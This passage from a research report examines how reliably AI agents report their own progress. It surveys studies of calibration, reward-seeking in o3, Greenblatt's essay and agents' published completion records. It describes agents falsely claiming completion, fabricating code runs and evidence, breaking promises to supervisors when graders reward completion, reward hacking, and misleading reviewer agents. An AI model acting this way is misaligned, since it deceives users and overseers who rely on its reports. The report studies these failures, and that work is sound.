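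Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates. In one case, an ordinary review gave a one-line fix for a library catalogue an 85% chance of success. The review that looked for bugs found that another part of the program would still drop the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance. That patch also failed. For GPT, however, the instruction lowered estimates by about the same amount on good and bad patches, so it improved calibration but did not help distinguish between them. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell more on bad patches, but again the difference was not statistically significant.

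*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a simulated home. Eight recent models each attempted 100 tasks, such as finding bread and eating it. In about half of the runs, the simulator caused at least one mishap, such as making the agent drop what it was holding, without sending an error message. Before each task, the agent listed the requirements it expected to meet. Afterwards, it listed the ones it believed it had met. Both times, it stated its confidence that the list was exactly right.

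All eight models assessed themselves more accurately after the task than before it, and their calibration error fell. For Claude Haiku 5.5 it fell from 0.26 to 0.09, and for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 0.55 to 0.35. Even so, the models generally claimed to have done more than they had. Late in a run, they also overestimated their current progress by 11 to 22 percentage points.

The researchers then fitted a simple correction to each model's stated confidence, as one might for Agent B. It cut DeepSeek's post-task calibration error from 0.35 to 0.14. This correction keeps the estimates in the same order, so it cannot improve discrimination.

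### Why hindsight helped more in the simulated home

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of metric. Kaddour and colleagues emphasize discrimination, while the main result of *EmbodiedMonitor* concerns accuracy. On discrimination, the *EmbodiedMonitor* result looks less impressive, since AUROC rose after the task for five models and fell for three. The two discrimination scores also measure different things. Kaddour and colleagues measure how well estimates separate completed tasks from failed ones, while *EmbodiedMonitor* measures how well confidence separates correct lists from incorrect ones. An agent that fails a task can still give a correct list afterwards by leaving out the requirement it did not meet.

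The studies also differ in who did the judging. Kaddour's reviewer was a fresh copy that had not done the work, whereas the household agent judged its own run with its full history. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had coding agents judge their own work, which helps separate the effect of who judges from the effect of the type of task. They asked ten models for an estimate after every tool call and again after submission.

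| Study | Who judged the finished work | Calibration, compared with the start | Discrimination, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues (coding) | A fresh copy that read the patch | Better for one of three models, worse for one | Lower for all three, not significantly |
| Barkan and colleagues (coding) | The agent itself | Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident; only GPT-4o grew much less so | Significantly better for four of ten |
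| *EmbodiedMonitor* (household) | The agent itself, with a final view of the room | Better for all eight | Higher for five of eight, lower for three |

An agent's hindsight can be useful in coding, but an agent can still misjudge work it did itself, including household tasks. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) had older models control a simulated robot. A heavily compressed version of DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in every trial, although it failed about 75 of its 306 attempts to swap a mug and a cube. The robot also stored its own verdicts as memories for later tasks, so a false report of success could mislead it again.

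Feedback is the most plausible remaining explanation. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, the agent automatically received a new picture and a list of object states every round, whereas Shaji's robot had to call a tool to look around. Kaddour's reviewer could not run the code, and hidden tests decided whether a patch worked. But no study varied only the feedback, and the models in *EmbodiedMonitor* are also much newer.

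Telling a model that it has failed does not eliminate its overconfidence. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, and told them the result of each one they accepted. The models could complete half of the contracts, but even after this feedback they predicted success more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did learn to turn down about half of the offers, so the feedback changed its decisions more than its stated confidence.

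### Progress reports in the middle of a task

Agents also report progress while they work, and many harnesses use those reports to decide whether to continue. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, customer-service agents had to end each message with one of four tags: gathering information, ready to act, changed something but not finished, or task completed. The experimenters worked out the correct tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the simulated system.

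On telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 correctly tagged their stage of the task more than 90% of the time before they acted and 87% to 89% of the time after the task was complete, but only 6% to 12% of the time in between. Across the five models that did worst in mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong but readable tags named a stage the agent had already passed, so premature claims of completion were not the main problem.

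Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did much better mid-task, when 74% to 100% of their reports were correct, but only 48% to 64% were correct once the task was complete. Every wrong report on a completed task named an earlier stage. An agent trying to look successful would be unlikely to describe finished work as unfinished, so these errors look more like confusion or caution than dishonesty. Some may come from the wording, since an agent that has handed a customer to a human might take "completed" to mean that the customer's problem is solved.

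The rise in false completion from 6.2% to 64.4%, mentioned earlier, comes from a separate, scripted test in which the agent had finished the first of two steps. After the experimenters removed the second step's tool and reassigned the step, the share of responses that gave a progress report rose from 31% to 76%, which accounts for some of the increase. The share of those reports that claimed completion also rose, from about 20% to 85%.

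Many of these agents may have meant that nothing remained for *them* to do. If so, the 64.4% measures neither lying nor false belief about the task, though a user who believed the reports would still be misled. In a follow-up with eight models that tested the two changes separately, each increased false reports of completion. Removing the tool also increased correct reports, because agents reported more often.

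In another sample of unfinished tasks that agents had reported as complete, the experimenters repeated the question 820 times and got the same wrong answer every time. This could mean that the agents sincerely misunderstood the tag or that they were repeating a lie.

### What would show that an agent knew

This report has so far said that an agent "knows" something if it would answer correctly when asked. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a more careful definition. It defines a model's "default belief" as what the model says consistently as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. The paper establishes the default belief by asking each question five times, and counts a later answer as a lie if it contradicts the default belief.

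An investigator could test an agent's report the same way, by copying the run just before the final message and asking several copies a neutral question, such as which files they have not opened. If the copies reliably name the unread files but the original agent reports reading everything, its report is false, and it could have told the user which files it had not read. If the copies also say they read everything, the agent is probably mistaken.

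OverclaimBench is a partial test of this kind, because the record that contradicts the claim was already in the agent's context, so the false claim can't be explained by a fault the agent never saw. Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. If the agents had merely lost count, one would expect more false claims when only a few files were left unread.

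However, an agent can have a record in its context and not use it. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, one agent dropped its bread, saw that its hand was empty and reported with 88% confidence that it had made progress, reasoning that it must have eaten, although the bread was visible on the floor and the agent's hunger reading had not changed. *Claim Laundering* (2026) tested models on steps in phone apps that had failed but were logged as successful. In 84% to 96% of cases, four models acted as if the step had worked, and the log influenced them more than what they could observe. An agent can make the same mistake with a subagent's report. Smyth and colleagues quote the system card for Opus 5, in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims "without verifying them".

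Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small model on logic puzzles about whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. Rewards that favored bluffing led the model to answer that statements followed when they did not. Before this training, the researchers had fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect the right answer from the model's internal activity, and it still worked after the model began to bluff. The model had therefore kept information that contradicted its answers, though a probe can't show that the model used that information when it answered. The result also comes from only one small model and one type of puzzle.

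Asking an agent a neutral question, such as which files it skipped, may lead it to check for the first time. A correct answer would then show only that it could have known earlier. Varying the incentive to report success would give stronger evidence of whether it knew. If pressure to report success changes the agent's report but not its answers to neutral questions, ignorance is a poor explanation for the false report. The experiments on tau2-bench, AppWorld and OverclaimBench did not include that comparison, so their rates of false reporting may include both honest mistakes and knowing falsehoods.

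## Incentives that push reports towards success

Most of the false reports in the experiments in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* made the work look better than it was, though a few agents reported finished jobs as unfinished. Merely losing track of the work would not explain this imbalance, because it would cause errors in both directions. Training is a likely reason, because it can reward an agent for appearing to succeed.

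### How a false claim earns a reward

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make it more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. The grader can be a person, a program that runs tests, or another language model.

Suppose a developer uses the shop's tax bug as a training task, with a grader that reads only the agent's closing message and a list of edited files. The agent tries the task twice, and both times it fixes the double charge on ordinary orders but not on gift cards. It admits this in the first closing message, but in the second it says that checkout now works. The grader can't place a test order, so the second attempt looks finished and gets the higher score. Training then makes the agent slightly more likely to report a partial fix as complete.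 Over thousands of tasks, these small changes can become a habit that nobody intended.

A grader that runs tests might catch the gift cards, but it would not read the agent's closing message. A failed attempt would receive no reward, however honestly the agent described it. Most successful attempts would end with a confident message, so training could reinforce the confident ending along with the good work.

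In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues mathematically analyzed training based on evaluations from people who see only part of what an agent does. In one of their examples, an agent installing software hides the error messages, so a failed installation leaves a clean log. They defined two ways such training can go wrong. In "deceptive inflation", the agent leads evaluators to overestimate its work more than an ideal agent would. In "overjustification", it does worse work than an ideal agent because it spends effort on making its work look good. They proved that if optimizing for these evaluations produces an agent that falls short of the ideal, the agent must do at least one of the two.

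In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models to win approval, then gave human evaluators a few minutes to judge each answer. Training made the models more convincing but no better at answering questions about a text or at programming. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programs.

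Those models were small, and developers now often use language models as graders, but the problem remains. The LLM judges that Advani tested rated false successes as more complete than honest failures, so training an agent to score well with such a judge would favor false claims of success.

Halstead and Westover consider a user who asks a model to reason in a particular way, and a grader who sees the answer but not the reasoning. If the model took a shortcut, the grader will, other things being equal, rate it highest if it claims to have followed the instructions. But if the shortcut produced a wrong answer, admitting uncertainty would probably reduce the penalty. A false claim therefore improves the rating only if the requested method would have led to the same answer. In a task about prime factors, a comment in the prompt about the number being prime made OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini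 more likely to lie about its reasoning.

### When a false claim pays

A simple model shows how often a grader has to catch false claims to discourage them. Suppose an agent has failed a task. It gains *R* from a false claim that the grader misses, loses *L* if the grader catches it, and gets *h* for admitting failure. If the grader catches a false claim with probability *p*, the claim earns on average

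(1 − *p*)*R* − *pL*.

This is more than *h* when

*p* < (*R* − *h*) ÷ (*R* + *L*).

| Gain from an undetected false claim (*R*) | Reward for admitting failure (*h*) | Loss if caught (*L*) | False claims pay if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 3 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 20% |

The first row represents a grader that gives 1 for apparent success and 0 for everything else. With that grader, an agent that fails loses nothing by claiming success, and it gains on average unless the grader catches every false claim. With a small reward for admitting failure, the grader needs to catch only 80% of false claims to remove this incentive. Adding a penalty for caught false claims, as large as the reward for success, lowers that to 40%.

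The formula describes what training selects for, whether or not agents do the calculation themselves. If attempts containing false claims score better on average, training will lead an agent to make more false claims, even if it has never represented a grader or a probability.

Raising the reward for admitting failure can also teach an agent to give up. Suppose an agent gets *R* for succeeding and *h* for admitting failure, whether or not it tried. If its chance of success is *q*, trying earns it on average only *q*(*R* − *h*) more than giving up. If *q* = 0.5 and *R* = 1, raising *h* from 0.2 to 0.6 cuts that gain from 0.4 to 0.2. One way to avoid this is to score admissions separately from the work, as OpenAI tried in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025).

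The model also predicts that false claims will be most common where the work is hardest to check. A grader can easily see whether a program runs, but may take days to find out whether a literature review left out the most important papers. If both tasks carry the same rewards and penalties, an agent has more incentive to skip the hard part of the review.

### When costless messages carry no information

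Economists have studied a more general version of this problem. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes a sender who knows something that a receiver needs to know. The sender can send any message without penalty, and the receiver can't check it. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

Suppose an agent has completed part of a job, and the owner considers every fraction from 0 to 100% equally likely. The owner wants an accurate estimate, but the agent wants the owner's estimate to be 10 percentage points too high. If the owner believed every report, the agent would add 10 points, and an owner who knew this would subtract them again. In Crawford and Sobel's model, exact reports are therefore not credible. With a bias of 10 points, the agent can credibly report at most whether it has completed less or more than 30% of the job. The owner then estimates 15% if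 the report is "less than 30%" and 65% if it is "more than 30%". An agent that has completed exactly 30% would like the owner to believe 40%, which is equally far from both estimates, so it has no reason to prefer either report. With a bias of 25 points or more, the owner learns nothing from the agent's reports.

A completion claim is simpler, because there are only two possible messages. If an agent always wants the owner to accept its work, a false "done" carries no penalty, and the owner is more likely to accept after hearing "done", then the agent will say "done" every time, and the likelihood ratio will be 1. Two of the agent designs in AppWorld behaved like this.

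Most agents are not at that extreme, so their claims of success carry some information. They do not always try to win acceptance, and false claims have consequences when somebody checks. Crawford and Sobel also assumed that both sides reason perfectly about each other, which neither agents nor their owners do. Their result still explains why asking an agent for a longer or more emphatic assurance achieves little, since an agent that failed can give the same assurance just as easily.

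### OpenAI's o3

The best-known case involves o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. That month Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, by Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues. The version they tested had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run code and defended these claims when users questioned them. In one conversation, a user asked for a large random prime number. The model gave a number and described a program it said it had used to test it. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model said it had made a copying error, and later said it had lost the real prime when it closed the program. In other conversations it claimed to have run code on its own laptop.

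Transluce compared several OpenAI models and found that those trained to reason at length made such claims more often than the ordinary chat models. It suggested several possible causes. Training that scores only final answers gives a model no reason to admit that it cannot solve a problem. A model that had tools during training might also act as if it still had them. o3 also could not see its reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, it had to either admit that it didn't know or make something up.

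*OpenAI's o3* (Interconnects) offered a similar guess, that training rewarded successful tool calls and sometimes counted fake ones as successful. OpenAI's own explanation, in the *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), was that reasoning models can learn overconfidence if graders mistakenly reward it, and can learn to trick faulty graders by claiming to have completed impossible tasks.

To counter this, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for saying so. Some coding tasks required hardware or network access that the agent did not have. In other tasks, the researchers disabled the browsing tool or made it return errors. In the simple model, this raised the reward for admitting failure and made false claims of full success almost certain to be detected, because the grader could treat any such claim as false.

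The remedy helped considerably. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about scientific charts, o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the share of deceptive responses fell from 4.8% to 2.1%. But developers can use this method only on failures they can anticipate and stage. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a test in which GPT-5, asked to report a refrigerator's temperature, invented a backup refrigerator and a reading for it. OpenAI still tests its newer models for deception, and in OverclaimBench its GPT-5.6 models misled readers about most of their incomplete reviews.

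Faulty grading may not explain everything o3 made up. Some users reported that it claimed to have spent a weekend on reading that had taken it less than a minute, and users have no obvious reason to prefer a slower answer. The model may have been imitating how a human colleague would describe the work, though a grader that rewarded signs of effort could also have encouraged the claim.

### Greenblatt's argument and the replies

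Ryan Greenblatt argued in an April 2026 Redwood Research essay, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, that leading models still had a general tendency to pursue the appearance of success. Drawing mainly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, he described agents that stopped early, oversold incomplete work and sometimes cheated without clearly saying so.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that a user could interrupt its tasks. The agent added new versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. Existing tests passed because they ran the unchanged code. In its summary, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the change, it said it had not.

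He then tried to stop agents from quitting early. His harness would not let an agent finish until it wrote a set phrase stating that the task and a checklist were complete. Agents sometimes wrote the phrase when it was false. Others cited time limits that did not exist. Separate reviewer agents helped, but persuasive write-ups from the original agent sometimes misled them. In his experience, a reviewer caught more cheating when he told it what kind to look for.

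Greenblatt calls this tendency "apparent-success-seeking". He attributes it to a mixture of habits that scored well in training, and doubts that agents are deliberately planning to deceive. He suspects that graders of hard-to-check tasks rewarded agents for skipping the parts where a failure would be obvious and not mentioning that they had skipped them. He says he has not seen Anthropic's models tell clear, intentional lies.

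These observations come from one researcher, Greenblatt, who did not use a fixed set of tasks or count successes. He acknowledges that he gives agents unusually hard and open-ended work, and often leaves them to run unsupervised. The simple model predicts the most false claims under these conditions. According to Smyth and colleagues, the evaluator METR also found more cheating on its hardest agent tasks, though a hard task is not always hard to check.

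In the LessWrong discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an employee of an AI company accepted most of these observations but objected to the overall picture. The employee argued that current models do not scheme against their developers or plan how to cover up mistakes, and that they generally admit mistakes when asked. A few years earlier, many people had expected worse from models this capable. Greenblatt agreed with much of this but was less sure that no OpenAI model had deliberately modeled its training process to get higher rewards.

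Other commenters questioned whether "misaligned" is the right word. They argued that some of the failures might be plain lack of skill, and that people in large organizations also downplay mistakes to win promotion. The comparison with people supports the argument about incentives, but it does not make an agent's reports more reliable. A habit learned in training also has a wider effect than one person's deception, because every copy of the model shares it.

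People also disagreed about whether the problem will fix itself. One commenter pointed out that some work is only hard to check at first. A strategy memo becomes easier to judge after six months, so developers could train on users' later complaints. Greenblatt worries that training on long-run outcomes could also teach agents to hide problems for longer. He gave about a 70% chance that these behaviors would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, but thought similar behavior would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what good work is. Anthropic said that Opus 4.7, released at about the same time, improved on many of these behaviors.

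### Reward-seeking, a wrongly learned goal or inability

Rewarding false claims could change an agent in different ways. It might become a reward-seeker, which works out what graders want and acts on that. It might instead learn a wrong goal without representing graders. A standard example is a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so the agent learned to run to the right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. An agent could similarly learn that jobs end with a confident list of achievements. Or the agent might just be unable to tell what it has and hasn't done.

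These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Does the report change if the agent comes to believe that graders reward honesty? | Does the agent answer a neutral question about its work correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Yes | Usually, unless it expects a false answer to score better |
| Wrongly learned goal | Little or not at all | Often |
| Inability | No | No |

Inability could explain some of the evidence, including the wrong progress reports on finished work. It explains the behavior of Greenblatt's agents less well, because they often admitted the gap as soon as he asked. In one case, a setup script printed errors, but the agent reported only that the job was done. The agent acknowledged the errors, which were already in its transcript, when he questioned it.

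Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested the first prediction by changing what models believed about graders. A model told directly what the grader wanted might have suspected a test, so they trained it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts instead. One copy of the model learned that graders rewarded completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. A model that follows the grader in both cases can't merely be following its developer's wishes.

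The researchers used intermediate versions of o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but could not complete its task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing graders reward completion | Broke the promise, believing graders reward honesty | Difference |
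|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was therefore far more sensitive to what it believed graders wanted. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern. In tests with neutral coding choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the models also sided with graders more as training went on. The models' preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

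Some versions of o3 reasoned openly about how they would be graded. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. Reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect this behavior, because a model can act on beliefs about graders without mentioning them. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter described a word game in which models learned to win points by insisting that obscure phrases were common, usually without mentioning this trick in their reasoning.

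Reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure, does not prove reward-seeking either. In a companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always tells the test program to skip difficult tests, which it could do from habit, without any idea of a grader. But the two can occur together. The researchers tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. Its tendency to side with graders on one coding choice was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

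The o3 results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but they come from unreleased versions without safety training. The tests also measured broken promises and falsified records rather than ordinary completion claims. One LessWrong commenter thought reward-seeking would explain all of Greenblatt's observations more simply than a mixture of habits. That may be right, but nobody has changed an agent's beliefs about graders and then measured how often it falsely claims to have finished a long job. Until someone does, the most reasonable view is that all three causes contribute.

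Training on known failures could weaken a habit of misreporting, but an agent that seeks reward might learn from it to be honest only where it expects a grader to check. Good results in an honesty test would then be weak evidence that its reports elsewhere are honest.

### Developers and operators

Developers also gain when reports look good, because they sell the models, and they choose the tests and write the system cards. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved much worse than he would have expected from Anthropic's system cards. He attributes part of the gap to his unusual tasks and part to Anthropic having tuned the models to its own measurements. He also suspects that commercial incentives may have played a role, but offers no direct evidence.

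Commercial incentives also encourage accurate reports, because customers who catch an agent lying about its work may stop paying for it. Developers therefore have a strong reason to fix false claims that customers notice, but a weaker one to fix those they don't. For example, a programmer soon discovers that a program does not start, but a manager may never learn that a market report left out half of the available evidence.

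A developer's unfavorable report about its own model deserves more weight, as an agent's admission does, because the developer would have little reason to publish such findings if they were false. OpenAI staff co-wrote the study that found reward-seeking in versions of o3, and Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure. Developers can still choose which unfavorable results to release, so outside evaluations remain useful. Højmark and colleagues cite one by METR, which detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

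Operators, the people and companies that run agents, have their own reasons to publish large numbers. A high count of completed goals can attract customers, investors or readers. Outsiders can rarely inspect the underlying records, so an operator who repeats an agent's inflated count runs little risk of being caught.

An operator can mislead readers even if every number is true. Suppose ten operators each give the same agent 20 goals, and it has a 60% chance of completing each one. On average, an operator will see 12 completed goals. But there is about a 74% chance that at least one operator will see 15 or more, and that operator has the most to gain from publishing. A reader who sees only that result will think the agent completes at least 75% of its goals. To interpret a published count, a reader needs to know how many runs took place and who chose which ones to report.

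## Goals generated: success rates on goals the agent sets itself

An agent that sets its own goals can choose what its success rate covers, much as an operator can choose which runs to publish. But as *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) points out, an agent's design and instructions always constrain its goals, even if the instruction is as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment".

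If the shop's owner asks her agent to find useful things to do for a month, it might report that it set 100 goals and achieved 83. Even if all 83 claims were true, she would know little about how well the agent did, because it decided what counted as a goal. It may have split errands to raise the count, merged several failing goals into one, or picked trivial goals, such as checking that the website is up. After missing a goal, it may have dropped it without saying so, or changed it from "win back lapsed customers" to "draft an email to lapsed customers". None of this has to be dishonest, since people revise their plans in these ways for good reasons.

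### The denominator problem

An agent's completion rate depends on which goals are counted. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of easy goals and 20% of hard ones. If half of its goals are easy, it completes 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55% overall. If nine-tenths are easy, it completes 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83%, even though its ability hasn't changed.

Bookkeeping can have a similar effect. Every row of this table describes the same agent.

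| What the agent does | Completed | Counted | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets 50 easy goals and 50 hard ones | 55 | 100 | 55% |
| Sets 90 easy goals and 10 hard ones | 83 | 100 | 83% |
| Sets 50 of each, then drops 25 failures | 55 | 75 | 73% |
| Sets 50 of each, then rewords 20 failures to match what it did | 75 | 100 | 75% |
| Sets 50 of each, then merges its 45 failures into 15 | 55 | 70 | 79% |
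| Sets 50 of each, then splits every success into three | 165 | 210 | 79% |

The success rate can also fall while an agent improves. If the agent learns to complete 95% of easy goals and 40% of hard ones, but now sets hard goals 90% of the time, its success rate drops from 55% to about 46%.

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) measured how much the two kinds of success can differ. They used a game with six potions, some requiring two ingredients in the right order and others four. On each of 144 turns, the player chose a potion, tried a recipe and learned whether it worked. The player then took a surprise test on all six potions. The researchers compared 175 people with several models, each of which played 50 times.

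| Player | Choices that were easy potions | Success on chosen potions | Success on all six potions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 88% | 68% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 7% | 16% |

GPT-5 had the highest success rate on the potions it chose, but on the test it did far worse than Gemini or the human players. It usually found one recipe and kept repeating it. Its median test score was 17%, the score a player would get by knowing only one of the six recipes.

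GPT-5 broke no rules, because nobody had asked the players to learn every recipe or told them about the test. It also ran with minimal reasoning. When Molinaro and colleagues prompted it to reason step by step, its success rate on the potions it chose rose to 99%, but its test score rose only to 32%.

### Two agents' published records

Two agents have published figures on more than a month of largely self-directed work. These accounts are illustrations rather than measurements, because the agents or their operators wrote them.

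*200 Cycles* reports that Living Board succeeded at 72% of its goals overall, including 78% of those it set itself and 43% of those its user set. The agent concludes that "self-directed goal setting works". With 47 goals in all, these percentages fit only 31 successes out of 40 for the agent's goals and 3 out of 7 for the user's. One more success would have raised the user's figure to 57%. Even if it made no difference who set a goal, three or fewer of the user's seven would succeed about 8% of the time by chance.

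The agent reports completing every goal that depended only on its own files and code, but only about 40% of those that needed an outside platform. It attributes its higher success rate on goals it set itself to proposing goals it could carry out.

Living Board counted blocked goals in the denominator of its success rate. Missing login details blocked nine goals, and by excluding them it could have reported success on 34 of 38, or 89%. But its list of goals was not stable. About 11% stalled or were merged into others before the agent had broken them into tasks, and it reopened about 6%, some because it had closed them too early.

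A later account, *What 222 Cycles Taught Me About Running an Autonomous Agent*, reports that 38 of 52 goals were completed. It also describes three sessions in a row that the agent logged as successes, although none of the work remained after the session ended. The agent took the first unblocked task. It could always write something, but publishing usually required a login, so it produced a great deal of work that had attracted no outside page views.

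The second agent runs operations for a company called Commit and publishes under the name Pico. In *3,000 Tasks, 6,773 Reflections, and the Same Mistake Six Times* (2026), Pico reports creating 3,083 tasks in 38 days and completing 81.2% of them. It set 92.2% of the tasks itself. Its completion rate would have been 86.5% if it had counted only tasks that ended in success or failure, not those it cancelled or never finished.

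Some of those tasks were repeats. The agent created 44 tasks to publish the same blog post, and all of them failed because the post needed a person's approval, which it never received. It created another 170 tasks about getting a badge from a website it could not influence.

Commit's agent failed at 13.4% of the tasks it set itself and 5.6% of those its human operator set, the opposite of Living Board's pattern. The 5.6% figure comes from only about eight failures in 142 tasks. Still, the two records give no reason to assume that self-set goals are always easier. An agent can choose tasks it knows it can do, but it can also choose tasks that depend on things outside its control.

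A companion post, Pico's *We Ran an Autonomous Agent for 38 Days* (2026), reports that the agent spent roughly 69% of its time monitoring. That figure is monitoring's share of the combined 1,192 monitoring tasks and 520 building tasks, not a share of time. Monitoring made up 39% of all tasks. Pico argues that an agent trying to complete many tasks will drift towards checking things because checking is low-risk. This is plausible, but neither post gives separate failure rates for monitoring and building. Commit had already argued that behavior is a better guide than self-description, so even these unflattering numbers support its case.

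### Free-choice weeks in the AI Village

The AI Village, run by the research initiative AI Digest, gives models from several companies their own computers and a shared chat. It started with four agents and has grown to 27, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The organizers usually assign a goal, but every few weeks they let the agents choose.

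AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) covers one such week in October 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro set out to automate news gathering but could not get past the login systems. It switched to compiling a news digest by hand, and the digest appears among the week's achievements. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether the goal is recorded before or after the switch.

AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) describes a free week in December when two Gemini agents began listing supposed computer bugs, until an organizer told them most were their own mistakes. In another free week, described in AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 52 essays and remarked that nobody had read them all. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported adding a section to a shared handbook, but the upload had failed and other agents found that the section did not exist; Haiku succeeded in adding it the next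 day.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote these weekly summaries, and AI Digest warns that they may contain errors. The summary for an earlier goal, in which the agents designed a benchmark and tested themselves on it, credits Claude Opus 4 with completing more than 50 benchmarks. But Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, reports that Opus 4 had claimed more than 50 and done only a fraction of them, so Sonnet 4.5's summary repeated an exaggerated claim as fact.

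The organizers found false claims in the agents' messages to outsiders too. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes agents promoting a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. The charity Heifer International turned it down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but "validated" it. Claude Opus 4.1, whose own notes recorded the rejection, soon told other organizations that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally.

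The organizers later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent said it would fabricate something and then did. They had found no such statement behind the Heifer claims, so a search for stated intent can miss serious falsehoods. Tekofsky adds that agents from late 2025 tended to be more truthful, and that the Village shows what agents can do rather than how often they do it.

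### How self-directed learners choose goals

Choosing feasible goals is a skill, and the shop's owner would benefit from an agent that had it. Commit's agent lacked it when it tried 44 times to publish a post without approval. A high completion rate on self-set goals is some evidence that an agent can predict what it can do, but it is weak evidence of how much it can do.

Researchers have long built agents that select their own goals or experiences. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) lists signals that such systems treat as progress, among them novelty, prediction error and learning progress. Learning progress is the change in an agent's success rate on a goal. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time before and after practice has made no progress, nor has one that always fails. A rise from 20% to 40% is a lot of progress. *MAGELLAN* (2025) describes a system that predicts an agent's learning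 progress from similarities between goals and uses the predictions to decide what the agent should practice.

Other systems reward difficulty more directly. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained one model both to invent programming puzzles and to solve them. The model gets no reward for inventing a puzzle that it always or never solves. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus its success rate on the puzzle. It gets 0.875 for inventing a puzzle that it solves once in eight attempts and 0.125 for one that it solves seven times in eight, although the second puzzle has the higher completion rate.

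In that system, ordinary software runs the code and checks each answer, so the model cannot grade its own work. The model trained without any human-written puzzles, yet it scored an average of 1.8 points higher on math and coding tests than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples.

### When the model also supplies the answers

Most math problems written in words have no program that can settle the answer. For *R-Zero* (2025), Huang, Yu and colleagues made two copies of a model, a challenger that writes problems and a solver that answers them. The solver answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If *p* is the share of answers that agree with it, the challenger earns

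1 − 2|*p* − ½|,

minus a penalty for repetitive questions. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree. The solver's agreement with itself therefore defines both how hard a problem is and what the right answer is.

The researchers sampled 200 problems from each of the first three rounds and compared the system's answers with GPT-4o's, which they treated as correct.

| Round | First-round solver's score on that round's problems | Self-generated answers that were correct |
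|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 79% |
| 2 | 53% | 69% |
| 3 | 47% | 63% |

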